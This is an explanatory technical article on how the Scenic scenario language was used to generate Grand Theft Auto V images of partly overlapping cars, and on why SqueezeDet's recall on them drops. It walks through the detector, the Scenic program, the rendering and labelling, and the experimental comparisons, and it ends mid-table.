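# Overlapping cars missed by SqueezeDet in Grand Theft Auto V scenes generated with Scenic

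## The detector, the scenario language and the claim

In *Scenic* (2019), Fremont, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues used a programming language of the same name to arrange cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. They tested SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects objects in road images, by measuring how many of the cars it found. After training on ordinary two-car images, SqueezeDet found 95.7% of the cars in new images of the same kind, but 82.1% when one car was partly behind the other.

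Averaged over eight separate trainings of the network, the share of cars missed rises from 4.3% in the ordinary images to 17.9% in the overlapping ones. "Ordinary" means that the program producing the images did not specify the relative position of the two cars. Some of these cars also overlap, meaning that their bounding boxes (the rectangles around them in the image) intersect, but the average overlap is much smaller. In the other set, the program deliberately places one car partly hidden behind the other from the camera's view.

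The case that overlap makes SqueezeDet miss more cars depends on this comparison, which is in an appendix. The paper's main experiment used different training images. In that experiment, a larger share of the detector's boxes were wrong on images of overlapping cars than on the comparison images, but it missed a smaller share of the cars.

The Scenic team chose overlap in advance, as "an obvious hard case" for a car detector, and wrote a program to produce it, rather than discovering the problem by searching for failures. They had some reason to expect the detector to miss overlapping cars. *SqueezeDet* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the detector, illustrates its typical errors with real street images, and the example of a missed object is a car that other cars overlap. That car is also heavily truncated, meaning that much of it lies outside the picture, so we can't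 tell from this example which difficulty caused the miss. The team did trace a different failure back from a single image, in which the detector reported one car standing alone as three cars.

### How SqueezeDet detects a car

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "car" and a score. Some detectors work in two stages, first proposing regions that might contain an object and then classifying each region. A single-shot detector does both in one pass through one network, which makes it fast. Wu and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and the company DeepScale, built the single-shot detector SqueezeDet for self-driving cars, which need to detect objects in real time on modest hardware. The network takes up 7.9 megabytes and processed 57.2 images a second on a desktop graphics card.

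The first part of the network turns the image into a feature map, a coarse grid with a long list of numbers at each position. It uses convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and steps that halve the resolution. In *Realtime Object Detection on the NAO Robot* (Nguyen, 2020), four halvings reduce an input of 1248 by 384 pixels, the resolution that the Scenic team also used, to a grid of 78 by 24. Each position on this grid corresponds to a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and has 768 numbers. The original SqueezeDet paper used slightly smaller images and had a grid of 76 by 22.

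Every grid position has nine anchor boxes, which are reference rectangles with fixed widths and heights. In *SqueezeDet*, the published workshop version of the paper, Wu, Iandola and colleagues (2017) say they picked the shapes with a method based on K-means clustering, so that the anchors resemble the boxes in the data. The smaller grid gives 76 × 22 × 9 = 15,048 candidate boxes per image, and the grid at the Scenic resolution gives 16,848. With 16 anchors per position instead of nine, the detector's mean score on KITTI, a benchmark of real street images, fell from 76.7 to 66.9.

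A final convolutional layer, ConvDet, then computes a set of numbers for each anchor. Four of them correct the anchor's position and shape. If the anchor has its centre at (x̂, ŷ), width ŵ and height ĥ, the predicted box has

- centre x = x̂ + ŵ·δx and y = ŷ + ĥ·δy
- width w = ŵ·exp(δw) and height h = ĥ·exp(δh)

where the four δ values are the network's output. Take an anchor 100 pixels wide with its centre at x = 400. An output of δx = 0.1 moves the centre to 410, and δw = 0.2 stretches the width to about 122.

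The fifth number is the confidence score, which estimates the probability that the box contains an object, multiplied by the intersection over union (IoU) of the predicted box and the object's true box. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The remaining numbers are class probabilities, three of them in the original detector, for car, cyclist and pedestrian. The box takes the class with the highest probability, and its final score is that probability times the confidence. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a box with confidence 0.75 and a car probability of 0.8 scores 0.6.

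Training needs images with ground-truth boxes, the rectangles that the labels give as the true positions of the objects. For each ground-truth box, the training procedure looks for the anchor with the largest IoU and makes that anchor responsible for the object. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, then has several parts:

- the squared error of the four corrections, for responsible anchors only, with weight 5
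- the squared error of the confidence score for responsible anchors, with weight 75
- the squared confidence score of every other anchor, with weight 100 spread over all of them
- a standard classification penalty (cross-entropy) on the class probabilities of the responsible anchors

In an image with two cars, training teaches at most two of the 16,848 anchors to report a car and pushes the confidence of the rest towards zero. The weights keep the far more numerous empty anchors from dominating training.

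The raw output of 15,048 boxes is far too long to use, and much of it is repetition, because neighbouring anchors tend to yield almost the same box around the same car. SqueezeDet first keeps only the 64 boxes with the highest scores. This saves computation in the next step, which compares boxes in pairs, by reducing the number of pairs from about 113 million to 2,016. It also loses some objects. On KITTI, Wu and colleagues found that the full set of boxes covered 91% of the objects, while the top 64 covered somewhat more than 80%.

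The next step is non-maximum suppression. As Nguyen describes it, the procedure takes a list of boxes, their scores and an overlap threshold. It keeps the box with the highest score and deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds the threshold. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring box not yet kept or deleted, until none remain.

Neither version of the SqueezeDet paper states the threshold. *RetinaMask* (2019), which describes a different single-shot detector, gives 0.4, used here as an example. If two level boxes of equal size are each 100 pixels wide, a threshold of 0.4 removes the lower-scoring one when they are offset horizontally by less than about 43 pixels. The calculation uses only rectangles and scores, so it cannot distinguish a duplicate box on one car from a correct box on a second car close behind it.

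### Scoring the detector

A small example illustrates the measures behind the headline figures. Suppose an image contains two well-separated cars, A and B, each with a ground-truth box 100 pixels wide and 50 high. The detector returns three boxes of the same size.

| Predicted box | Score | Where it lies | IoU with nearest car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 pixels to the right of car A | 90/110 = 0.82 | detection |
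| 2 | 0.7 | on empty road | 0 | false positive |
| 3 | 0.5 | 20 pixels to the right of car B | 80/120 = 0.67 | detection |

The Scenic team counted a predicted box as a detection if its IoU with a ground-truth box was above 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real car, here 2/3. Recall is the share of real cars detected, here 2/2, and one minus recall is the share missed.

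If box 3 lies 40 pixels from car B instead of 20, its IoU drops to 60/140, or 0.43, and it no longer counts as a match. Precision falls to 1/3, and recall falls to 1/2 because car B now has no matching box. A "missed" car in these statistics may therefore be one that the detector found but outlined poorly. The cut-off of 0.5 is fairly lenient compared with the IoU of 0.7 that Wu and colleagues use when they show a localisation error on KITTI. Box 3 would have failed that stricter standard even in its first position.

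For each test set, the team averaged precision and recall over the images. They needed both measures because an image of one car that the detector reports as three has a recall of 100% but a precision of 33.3%.

Average precision (AP) summarises how precision changes as the detector accepts boxes with lower and lower scores. It is not the average of the precision over the test images. In the example, accepting only box 1 gives a precision of 1 at a recall of 1/2. Adding box 2 lowers precision to 1/2 and leaves recall unchanged. Adding box 3 raises recall to 1 and precision to 2/3. A common method takes the highest precision reached at each level of recall or beyond, then averages these values over the recall range. This gives 1 for the first half of the range and 2/3 for the second, so AP is about 0.83. If the box on the empty road had had the lowest score instead of the middle one, AP would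 have been 1, with the same final precision and recall, because a false box lowers AP only when it scores higher than a correct box.

### Scenes, scenarios and the game

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, which means its programs can make random choices and set conditions that the outcome must meet. Running a Scenic program produces a scene, which specifies the position, heading, model and colour of each car, the camera position, the time of day and the weather. "A red van 12 metres ahead at noon in the rain" is close to describing a scene. The program defines a scenario, which is a probability distribution over scenes. For example, the scenario "two cars somewhere in view, each facing within 10 degrees of the direction of the road" covers an endless number of scenes, some more probable than others.

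Scenic is built around geometry. In one of the team's examples, a program picks a random point on the visible part of the kerb and places a car with the phrase `Car left of spot by 0.5`, which puts it half a metre from that point, towards the road. A small addition turns the car 10 to 20 degrees away from the line of the kerb, in either direction, so that each run produces a different badly parked car.

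Conditions in a Scenic program narrow the distribution of scenes it generates. If a program draws a number x evenly between 0 and 1 and then adds `require x > 0.5`, Scenic discards every run that fails the condition, leaving values spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. A programmer can also require a condition to hold with at least a given probability, for example to ensure that enough training images show a certain feature. By default, objects may not intersect one another, must lie within the permitted area, and must be visible from the ego car, the car whose viewpoint the game uses for the picture.

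Scenic could keep throwing runs away forever if a program's requirements are impossible or nearly impossible to meet. The reasonable scenarios that the team tried needed several hundred attempts at most, which took a few seconds per scene. Scenic also rules out some unworkable positions before it starts, such as points too close to the edge of the road for a car to fit, which could cut the number of attempts by a factor of three or more.

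The distinction between scene and scenario matters for the main result because recall is a rate over a population of images. A single image in which the detector misses a car is little evidence of how often that happens. The 95.7% and 82.1% figures estimate recall under two scenarios. Each scenario is a short program that defines its population, so anyone can read the definition, generate new images from it, or change one line and measure recall again.

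Scenic only decides where things go, so the team used Grand Theft Auto V to turn the scenes into images. A game engine has two advantages over a camera on a real car. First, software places every car, so it can label the images by working out each car's rectangle without anyone drawing it by hand. Second, the experimenter controls the scene. A program can produce a thousand images of one car partly behind another on demand, with the weather and time of day fixed or varied at will, whereas a photographer would have to wait for such scenes or stage them. The team noted that with synthetic images, the limit is the resources needed for training rather than the supply of data.

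Rendering images does not by itself provide that control. The "Driving in the Matrix" data set, the baseline in the team's main experiment, also comes from Grand Theft Auto V, but its makers let the game's AI drive around at random and took screenshots at intervals. Rare arrangements of cars therefore appear only as often as the game produces them.

Using a game also has the drawback that its images are not photographs. Detectors trained on the "Matrix" images performed well on real ones, so rendered images clearly share a good deal with real ones. But the overlap figures come only from rendered images, and the size of the drop could be quite different on a real street.

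### Publication history

The work first appeared as a UC Berkeley technical report in April 2018, and a version followed on the preprint server arXiv that September. The team presented the paper on 24 June 2019 at PLDI, a programming languages conference. The full version of *Scenic* is 41 pages long and includes the appendix with the two-car comparison. A longer article, Fremont, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), appeared online in 2022 and in the 2023 volume of the journal *Machine Learning*. By then Fremont and colleagues had extended the language from still scenes to the behaviour of cars and other agents over time.

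## Writing a scenario for partly overlapping cars

Fremont and colleagues needed only five statements to describe the overlapping cars, after a line that loads their library of Grand Theft Auto V roads and car models. The first two statements set up the camera:

```
wiggle = (-10 deg, 10 deg)
ego = EgoCar with roadDeviation wiggle
```

In the 2019 version of Scenic, two numbers in brackets mean a number drawn uniformly from the range between them (later versions write `Range` in front). The first statement picks an angle of up to 10 degrees either way. The second creates the ego car and turns it by that angle from the direction of the road. Neither statement gives the ego car a position, so Scenic uses the library's default, a random point on the road. The ego car never appears in the picture because Scenic's source code uses its position and heading for the camera and passes only the other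 cars to the game as vehicles.

The third statement adds the first car in the picture and names it `c`:

```
c = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

The word `visible` puts the car at a random point in the ego car's field of view. Fremont's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Improvisation* (2019), gives the library's settings for this field as a slice of a circle 80 degrees wide and 30 metres deep. The slice widens with distance, so half of its area lies more than 21 metres from the camera. Scenic would reject a car out of view anyway, but choosing points only within the field of view avoids trying points all over the map.

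`resample(wiggle)` draws a new angle for this car. Without it, the car would reuse the ego car's angle, because Scenic draws `wiggle` once and reuses the value. Each angle is relative to the direction of traffic at that car's position, so cars on a bend turn with the road, and a car on the other side of a two-way road can face the camera.

The fourth statement chooses a sideways distance for the second car:

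```
leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * (1.25, 2.75)
```

`Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks 1 or −1 with equal probability. The program multiplies the result by a distance between 1.25 and 2.75 metres, which gives a positive number for the right and a negative one for the left. Scenic does not allow a random value to decide which statement runs next, so the program uses this multiplication instead of branching to "left" or "right".

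The last statement creates the second car:

```
Car beyond c by leftRight @ (4, 10), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

The `@` sign joins a sideways distance and a forward distance into one vector. The second car goes 4 to 10 metres further from the camera than `c`, and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side of the line from the camera through `c`. These distances are between the cars' centres, so the gap between the bumpers is much smaller.

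The two-car program, which supplies the ordinary images, starts with the same two statements. It then has the line `Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)` twice, so each car gets its own random place in the field of view and some pairs overlap by chance. A car 2.2 metres wide and 21 metres away fills about 6 degrees of the 80-degree view. Two such cars in random directions within that view would overlap about one time in seven. The true rate is probably higher, because cars on roads tend to be near the middle of the picture.

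### What "beyond" does

The short program depends on `beyond`, which places an object relative to a line of sight. Scenic's *Specifiers Reference* gives the example `beyond taxi by (0, 3)`, meaning three metres directly behind the taxi as the camera sees it, whichever way the taxi faces.

Written out, the rule is simple vector arithmetic. Let E be the position of the ego car and C the position of the first car. Let u be the vector of length 1 pointing from E towards C, and r the same vector turned 90 degrees to the right. For a sideways distance s and a forward distance g, the second car goes to

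P = C + s·r + g·u

Suppose the ego car is at (0, 0) and the first car at (6, 8), which is 10 metres away. Then u = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (0.8, −0.6). With s = 2 and g = 5, the second car goes to (6, 8) + (1.6, −1.2) + (3, 4) = (10.6, 10.8).

Placing the second car further along the road would not reliably produce an overlap. If the first car is 15 metres ahead of the camera and 6 metres to the left on a straight road, the line of sight to it runs at about 22 degrees to the road. A second car 7 metres further along the road is then 2.6 metres to the right of that line, and may be fully visible. To correct for this, the programmer would have to work out the angle to the first car and rotate the offset by hand, which `beyond` does automatically for every position of the first car.

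A programmer could also require the cars in the two-car program to overlap, but Scenic would then discard most of the scenes it drew, perhaps six in seven by the estimate above. `beyond` instead places the cars so that they overlap, and Scenic discards scenes only for other reasons.

### The built-in requirements

Once a program has drawn all its random values, Scenic checks its three default rules. For this program, these rules concern each car's footprint, the rectangle it covers seen from above.

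- Each footprint must lie entirely on the road. The GTA library sets the road as the permitted area, although its road map had errors.
- No two footprints may intersect. This includes the ego car's, so no car can stand on top of the camera.
- At least part of each footprint must lie in the ego car's field of view.

The visibility rule depends only on angle and distance and, as Fremont notes, does not account for one object blocking the view of another. (*3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, on a later version of the language, describes visibility checks that do.) A car completely hidden behind another would therefore count as visible under the 2019 rule. In the overlap program, only the sideways shift of at least 1.25 metres makes such complete overlap less likely.

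Scenic enforces the rules by rejection sampling, discarding every run that fails and starting again. If one run in 200 passes, a scene takes 200 runs on average. The method works for any condition that Scenic can check. It also leaves the relative probabilities of the valid scenes unchanged, so if one valid scene was twice as likely as another before the check, it still is afterwards. Scenic now limits the number of attempts, so contradictory rules can no longer make it run forever.

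Scenic discards the whole scene when a rule is broken, so the rules also influence choices that seem unrelated to them. If the second car lands on the pavement, Scenic draws a new position for the camera too. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds on a wide road and one in 500 on a narrow road of the same total area. The wide road will then supply ten times as many images, even though the program initially places the ego car on both equally often.

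The visibility rule has a similar effect on distance. If the first car is 28 metres away, a second car 10 metres beyond it would be out of range, so Scenic rejects the scene. The first car therefore tends to be closer to the camera in the scenes that remain. The two-car program does not link the cars' positions in this way, so the two sets of images probably differ in the cars' distances as well as in their overlap.

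### Which positions the collision rule removes

The program allows the centres of the cars to be as little as 4 metres apart along the line of sight, but every car model in the library is longer than that. The collision rule therefore rules out positions where both the forward and the sideways distances are small.

The footprints of two cars parallel to the line of sight intersect if the sideways distance between their centers is less than their average width and the forward distance is less than their average length. Scenic's source code lists the dimensions of the 13 models the program chooses from. The Blista is the smallest, and the Granger and one other model share the largest dimensions.

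| Two cars of this size | Width × length | They collide if the sideways distance is below | and the forward distance is below | Share of the range removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blista | 1.76 × 4.10 m | 1.76 m | 4.10 m | 0.6% |
| Average of the 13 models | 2.22 × 5.12 m | 2.22 m | 5.12 m | 12% |
| Granger | 3.03 × 5.95 m | 3.03 m (always true) | 5.95 m | 32% |

The last column gives the removed area as a share of the whole range, which is 1.5 metres wide and 6 metres deep. The average across all pairings of the 13 models is about 13%. Cars at an angle to each other take up more room, so the boundary shifts a little from scene to scene.

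The removed pairs would have stood closest together. They include many that would have overlapped heavily in the picture, and some wide cars at larger sideways distances. Two Blistas can be placed across almost the whole range, while two Grangers must be nearly 6 metres apart. Large cars therefore appear slightly less often than they would if the library's equal odds for each model were preserved.

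### How much of the second car is hidden

The size of the overlap in the picture depends on perspective as well as on the distances in the program. For example, suppose two cars, each 1.9 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, are on level ground, and a camera 1.5 metres above the road looks squarely at their backs. The first car is straight ahead with its rear face 15 metres away, and the second car's rear face is 22 metres away. The 7 metres between the rear faces is the middle of the program's range. We can simplify the arithmetic by treating each car as a flat rectangle at its rear face.

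Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so the second car, at 22 metres, looks the same as a copy at 15 metres scaled to 15/22, or about 0.68, of its size. That copy would be 1.30 metres wide and 1.02 metres high.

At a sideways distance of 1.25 metres, the second car's inner edge is 1.25 − 0.95 = 0.30 metres from the centre line, which scales to 0.20 metres. The first car extends to 0.95 metres, so it covers 0.75 metres of the second car's scaled width of 1.30 metres, or about 58%. Both roofs are level with the camera, so the tops of the two boxes line up in the picture. The full boxes have areas of 2.85 and 1.32 square metres and overlap by 0.76 square metres. Their IoU is 0.76/(2.85 + 1.32 − 0.76), or about 0.22.

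| Sideways distance | Second car's width hidden | IoU of the full boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 58% | 0.22 |
| 1.75 m | 31% | 0.11 |
| 2.25 m | 5% | 0.02 |
| 2.75 m | 0% | 0 |

In this flat version, the boxes separate at 2.34 metres. A real car also has sides, and the far end of the second car's visible side appears closer to the middle of the picture. For a car 4.9 metres long, the boxes therefore separate at about 2.65 metres. At 2.75 metres they do not overlap, so the program can produce a scene that satisfies every rule but has no overlap in the image.

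Probably only a minority of the program's scenes lack overlap. The average model in the library is 2.2 metres wide, and two cars of that width at the same distances would overlap across nearly the whole range.

At the other extreme, the first car can hide the second completely. Suppose a Granger is in front at 15 metres and a Blista is behind it at 22 metres, 1.25 metres to the side. Scaled to the Granger's distance, the Blista's outer edge is 1.45 metres from the centre line, while the Granger extends to 1.51. If the Granger is also tall enough, no part of the Blista appears in the picture, and no detector could find it. This requires a front car that is unusually wide or very close to the camera.

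IoU is also a poor guide to how much of a car is hidden. With the same 1.9-metre cars and a sideways distance of 1.25 metres, moving the pair to 10 and 17 metres raises the hidden share to 69%, while moving them to 20 and 27 metres lowers it to 52%. The IoU is about 0.22 in both cases, because at the closer placement the first box covers more of the second, but the second box is smaller relative to the first.

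### Measured overlap, and a stricter scenario

Fremont and colleagues measured the overlap in the images that their programs generated. Their appendix plots the distribution of the IoU between the two cars' boxes for 1,000 training images from each program. The plot shows the number of images on a logarithmic scale, which keeps rare values visible but makes large differences between the two sets look smaller than they are.

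Each set contains some images that resemble those in the other. If overlap itself makes the detector miss cars, sorting the images by their measured overlap should therefore widen the recall gap beyond the one between 95.7% and 82.1%.

A `require` statement could make the overlap scenario stricter. After naming the second car `d`, by putting `d =` in front of the last statement, a programmer could add:

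```
halfC = 0.5 * c.width / (distance to c)
halfD = 0.5 * d.width / (distance to d)
require abs(leftRight) / (distance to d) < halfC + halfD
```

Scenic's *Operators Reference* defines `distance to` as the distance from the ego car unless the program gives another starting point. Dividing a car's half-width by its distance gives roughly half the angle the car fills in the camera's view. The left side of the last line is roughly the angle between the centres of the two cars. If that angle is smaller than the sum of the two half-angles, the boxes must overlap horizontally, and on level ground they also overlap vertically.

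If the 1.9-metre cars above are both 4.9 metres long, the condition accepts sideways distances up to about 2.29 metres. It is stricter than necessary because it uses the distances to the cars' centres and ignores their visible sides. Some pairs that overlap slightly will fail it, but every pair that passes should have overlapping boxes.

Deleting `+ halfD` would require the centre of the second car to lie behind the first, hiding at least half of the second car's width. In the same example, only distances from 1.25 to 1.33 metres would then pass, about one-eighteenth of the range. Scenic would need many more attempts per scene, so a programmer who wanted heavy overlap would do better to lower the 1.25-metre minimum as well. Wide cars and pairs close to the camera pass either condition more easily, so they would appear more often. A change in recall under the stricter scenario could therefore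 come partly from the different mix of models and distances.

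## Rendering and labelling the scenes in Grand Theft Auto V

Scenic needs the locations of the roads to place cars on them. Grand Theft Auto V does not make its map available to other programs, so Fremont and colleagues reconstructed it from an overhead image of the game world, taken from an online interactive map.

They first converted the picture to black and white, with roads in white and everything else in black. By default, the library places cars in the white areas. To get the kerbs, they then found the borders of these areas with an edge detector, which picks out sharp changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels.

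The picture does not show which way traffic flows, so for each kerb point X, the team found the nearest kerb point Y on the other side of the road. They assumed that traffic runs at right angles to the line XY, in opposite directions on either side of its midpoint. For example, if X is on the west kerb of a north-south road and Y is directly across from it, XY runs east to west, so traffic runs north and south. If cars keep to the right, those in the eastern half head north. The team found this method more robust than following the direction of the edges in the picture. Scenic's code stores a direction for each kerb point and gives every position on the road the direction of the closest kerb point.

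The method treats every road as two-way, so on a one-way street or one side of a divided highway, it would point about half of the cars against the traffic. At a junction, the nearest point across the road may be around a corner, which would skew the direction.

Fremont and colleagues also report that some cars ended up on pavements or on medians, the strips between opposing lanes. Scenic's rules could not catch these cars because the rule that a car must lie on the road uses the same map. A car on a pavement that the map marks as road therefore passes the check. The team removed the bad images by hand.

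Because the team also filtered images by hand, the Scenic program does not completely define the population of images. Anyone who reruns the overlap program also has to repeat that filtering, and the paper does not report how many images the team removed. The filtering probably changed the mix of places a little, since it would remove more images from places where the map was worse.

Kim, Gopinath and colleagues later found that they could not extract lanes or traffic lights from the game. They had to describe each car's position relative to other cars, which made their programs hard to read as the number of cars grew. This limitation matters less for the overlap program, which positions the second car by the line of sight and needs no lanes.

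### From a scene to an image

Scenic passes each finished scene to a plugin for the game, which the team based on an existing tool called DeepGTAV. The data for one scene consist of

- the position and heading of the camera
- the time, as an hour and a minute
- the type of weather
- the model, colour, position and heading of every other car

The plugin creates the cars, sets the time and weather, and captures the picture. The overlap program and the two-car program specify only where the cars are and which way they face. The rest comes from the library's defaults:

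| Property | Default |
|---|---|
| Car model | 13 of the more than 300 models in the game, all equally likely |
| Colour | based on statistics of car colours in North America |
| Time of day | any time in the 24 hours, all equally likely |
| Weather | 14 types, including clear skies and snow, with milder weather more likely |

None of Scenic's rules depends on the time of day or the weather, so before the manual filtering the two sets have the same mix of day and night, rain and sunshine, apart from random variation.

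The 2019 version of Scenic works on a flat plane, but the game has hills. The interface code gives the camera and every car the same height value, 60, so the plugin or the game presumably moves them to the ground. On a slope, the cars can overlap differently in the picture than they would on flat ground. More of the second car shows above the first if the road climbs away from the camera, and the second car may disappear if the road drops behind a crest.

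The game also adds pedestrians to the streets, but the scene data have no entry for them, so a Scenic program cannot set their number or positions. A pedestrian could hide part of a car that the image should show clearly, and an analysis that explains failures only by the program's variables would not account for this. The comparison between the two sets is less affected, as long as pedestrians block cars about equally often in both.

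In the last step before detection, the team resized the captured images from 1920 pixels wide and 1200 high to 1248 by 384. If they didn't crop the images, the width shrank to 65% and the height to 32%, so each car looks about twice as wide for its height as it did in the game. To keep the proportions, they would have had to crop each captured image to about 591 rows, less than half its height.

For example, a car 22 metres from the camera might have a rear face 1.9 metres wide and 1.5 metres high. If the picture spans the 80 degrees of Scenic's field of view, the rear face fills about 99 by 78 pixels in the captured image and about 64 by 25 after resizing. Each position on SqueezeDet's feature map corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, so the car is four positions wide but only about one and a half high.

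Squashing the image does not affect the scoring, because it shrinks all areas by the same factor and so leaves the IoU of two boxes unchanged. SqueezeDet can learn the squashed shapes if its training images were squashed the same way, but it has less vertical detail to work with, especially for distant cars.

### What a ground-truth box covers

Software can label a partly hidden car by taking its position and size from the game and drawing a rectangle around the whole car, including the part behind another car. It can also find the pixels where the car shows and draw the rectangle around only those. The game can supply the data for either method. DeepGTAV's *Ground Truth Data Generation for UAV Object detection*, which documents a later derivative of the tool, lists both bounding boxes and object segmentation (a record of which pixels belong to which object) among its outputs.

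Fremont and colleagues do not state how the Scenic images or the Matrix images were labelled, and Scenic's interface code has no labelling step. Matthew Johnson-Roberson and colleagues made the Matrix images for *Driving in the Matrix* (2017), to test whether virtual worlds could replace human annotation. The game's AI did the driving, so they did not need a reconstructed road map, but they also had no program specifying how much one car should hide another.

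Drawing the labelled boxes on a few images of half-hidden cars would show whether each box covers the whole car or only the visible part. This matters because a detector that outlines a car correctly under one convention can fail the test under the other.

In the earlier example of two 1.9-metre-wide cars, with their rear faces 15 and 22 metres away and the camera level with their roofs, 42% of the second car's width is visible at a sideways distance of 1.25 metres. If the label covers the whole second car and the detector draws a perfect box around the visible part, the predicted box lies entirely inside the label. The IoU is therefore the area of the predicted box divided by the area of the label, which is 0.42, below the cut-off of 0.5. The car then counts as missed and the box as a false positive. Even if the detector finds the first car perfectly, both precision and recall for this image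 are 50%.

The IoU is also 0.42 if the label covers only the visible part of the car and the detector draws a box around all of it.

A conflict between conventions would cause a failure only when the first car hides more than half of the second, which happens at sideways distances below about 1.39 metres. At 1.75 metres, 69% of the second car is visible, so a box around the visible part passes. For cars of this size and at these distances, the conflict would therefore cause failures in only about the closest tenth of the program's sideways range. These failures would be more common when the front car is wider or closer to the camera.

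The height of the camera matters too. If we raise it from 1.5 to 2 metres, a thin strip of the second car appears above the roof of the first, across the second car's full width. Under both conventions, the rectangle is then the same, whether it is drawn around the visible parts of the second car or around the whole car.

The team's overlap measurements suggest that the Scenic labels may put boxes around whole cars, including the hidden parts. With the camera level with the roofs, boxes around only the visible parts would meet at the edge of the front car without overlapping, however much of the second car was hidden. But the average IoU between the two cars' boxes was much higher in the overlap set than in the two-car set, which whole-car boxes explain more easily. The evidence is weak, though, because boxes around the visible parts can also overlap when the camera is higher.

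Whole-car labels would also give a ground-truth box to a car completely hidden behind another, so recall for that image could not exceed 50%. If two in every hundred images contained such a car, the highest possible average recall would be 99%.

In the two-car comparison, the training and test images came from the same pipeline, so SqueezeDet presumably learned to draw boxes by the same convention as the test labels. But in the main experiment, the team trained it on Matrix labels and tested it on Scenic images, so a difference between the two labelling conventions could lower its score even when it detected the car correctly.

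### Repeating the test now

Anyone repeating the test could still use the game. As of December 2026, the current release of Scenic is 3.1.1. The project's list of interfaces, *Supported Simulators*, includes Grand Theft Auto V and points to example files for all the scenarios in the 2019 paper. Importing the scenes and capturing images still requires a separate plugin.

The old programs need small changes to run in the current language. Besides writing `Range` before random ranges, the user must now put `new` before each new object, as Scenic's tutorial shows. The end of the overlap program becomes:

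```
leftRight = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
new Car beyond c by leftRight @ Range(4, 10), with roadDeviation resample(wiggle)
```

For a new study, the driving simulator CARLA is probably a better choice. Fremont and colleagues had connected Scenic to it by 2019 for scenarios that need more control than the game provides. According to CARLA's guide to running Scenic programs, the user supplies a map file that describes the road network. Scenic can then read the roads from the file instead of inferring them from a picture, which should remove most of the need to filter images by hand. The researcher could also save both kinds of box for every car and measure how much the choice between them changes recall.

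CARLA has different car models, streets and graphics, so a new experiment there would test whether the effect of overlap extends beyond Grand Theft Auto V. It would not check the 95.7% and 82.1% figures exactly.

Scenic also works with several other simulators. Version 3.1.0 added an interface to the driving simulator MetaDrive and experimental support for sensors in both MetaDrive and CARLA. Other interfaces include Webots for robots, X-Plane for aircraft, and a simple built-in simulator that draws scenes from above, which is useful for checking a program before rendering anything. The interface to the driving simulator LGSVL is still listed, but Scenic's developers have deprecated it and direct its users to Scenic 2.

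Scenic 3 represents objects in three dimensions, and its visibility test can account for objects in the way. The test should therefore reject scenes in which the front car completely hides the second and keep those in which it hides only part of it. However, Scenic's Grand Theft Auto V library still defines cars with the two-dimensional class `Object2D`. A useful first check for anyone returning to the game would be to place a small car directly behind a large one and see whether the test rejects the scene.

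## Measuring the failure and separating overlap from other causes

Fremont and colleagues twice compared SqueezeDet's performance on overlapping cars with its performance on other cars. They trained it on Matrix images in the main experiment and on two-car images in the appendix. The table gives the results, averaged over eight training runs, from before they added any overlap images to the training sets.

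| Training images | Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 Matrix | 200 Matrix | 72.9% | 37.1% |
| 5,000 Matrix | 200 overlap | 62.8% | 65.7% |
| 1,000 two-car | 400 two-car | 96.5% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 two-car | 400 overlap | 94.6% | 82.1% |

Precision is lower on overlapping cars in both experiments, but recall is higher in one and lower in the other. After training on Matrix images, the detector found a much larger share of the cars in the overlap set than in the Matrix test images.

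### Why the Matrix comparison is hard to interpret

Fremont and colleagues took the lower precision as a sign that the network draws worse boxes for overlapping cars, even though many of its training images contain them. They presumed that recall was higher because every overlap image has exactly two cars, while a Matrix image can have many.

Recall is the share of labelled cars that the detector finds, so a larger number of cars does not lower it by itself. Which cars are labelled matters more. In *Driving in the Matrix*, Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016) labelled the Matrix images starting from a rough box that the game supplied for each car near the player. They tightened each box using two records that the graphics card keeps for every pixel: the type of object and its distance. They then added boxes for visible cars that were too far away for the game to simulate their physics.

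Scenic's cars, by contrast, are all within about 30 metres of the camera. In the earlier example, the rear face of a car 22 metres away fills about 64 by 25 pixels after resizing. At 100 metres it would fill about 14 by 6, smaller than one 16-by-16 patch of SqueezeDet's grid. If many of the labelled Matrix cars are that small, a recall of 37.1% is not surprising and has little to do with overlap.

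The higher recall on the overlap set does not rule out a serious problem with hidden cars. A detector that always found the front car and never the one behind it would still have a recall of 50% there, well above 37.1%. The Matrix-trained detector missed 34.3% of the cars in the overlap test images, nearly twice the 17.9% missed after training on two-car images.

Like recall, average precision (AP) is misleading on its own because it makes overlapping cars seem the easier case. In the appendix, Fremont and colleagues report an AP of 36.1 on the Matrix test images and 61.7 on the overlap set.

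The lower precision is also weak evidence about overlap, because at least three other differences could have caused it:

- **Number of cars.** One false box alongside two correct ones gives a precision of 67%. One false box alongside eight correct ones gives 89%. A detector that makes the same number of false boxes per image will therefore have lower precision on images with few cars.
- **Labels.** The tightened Matrix boxes cover only the visible part of a hidden car, and SqueezeDet learned from them. If the Scenic labels cover whole cars, this conflict alone could turn some correct detections into false positives.
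- **Source of the images.** The Matrix test images come from the same collection as the training images, while the overlap images come from a different capture process, with different rules for weather and for where cars appear.

The team could have checked all three by testing the Matrix-trained detector on ordinary two-car images. If precision had been about 63% there too, overlap would not be the reason for the drop. But they tested it only on Matrix and overlap images, so we can't tell from the main experiment whether overlap makes SqueezeDet miss cars, or even whether it lowers precision.

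### The two-car comparison, counted in cars

The appendix experiment, which the team ran "for a cleaner comparison", avoids these problems. Each test set has 400 images with two cars per image, or 800 cars in total. Because every image has the same number of cars, averaging recall over images gives the same result as dividing the number of cars found by 800.

| | Two-car set | Overlap set |
|---|---|---|
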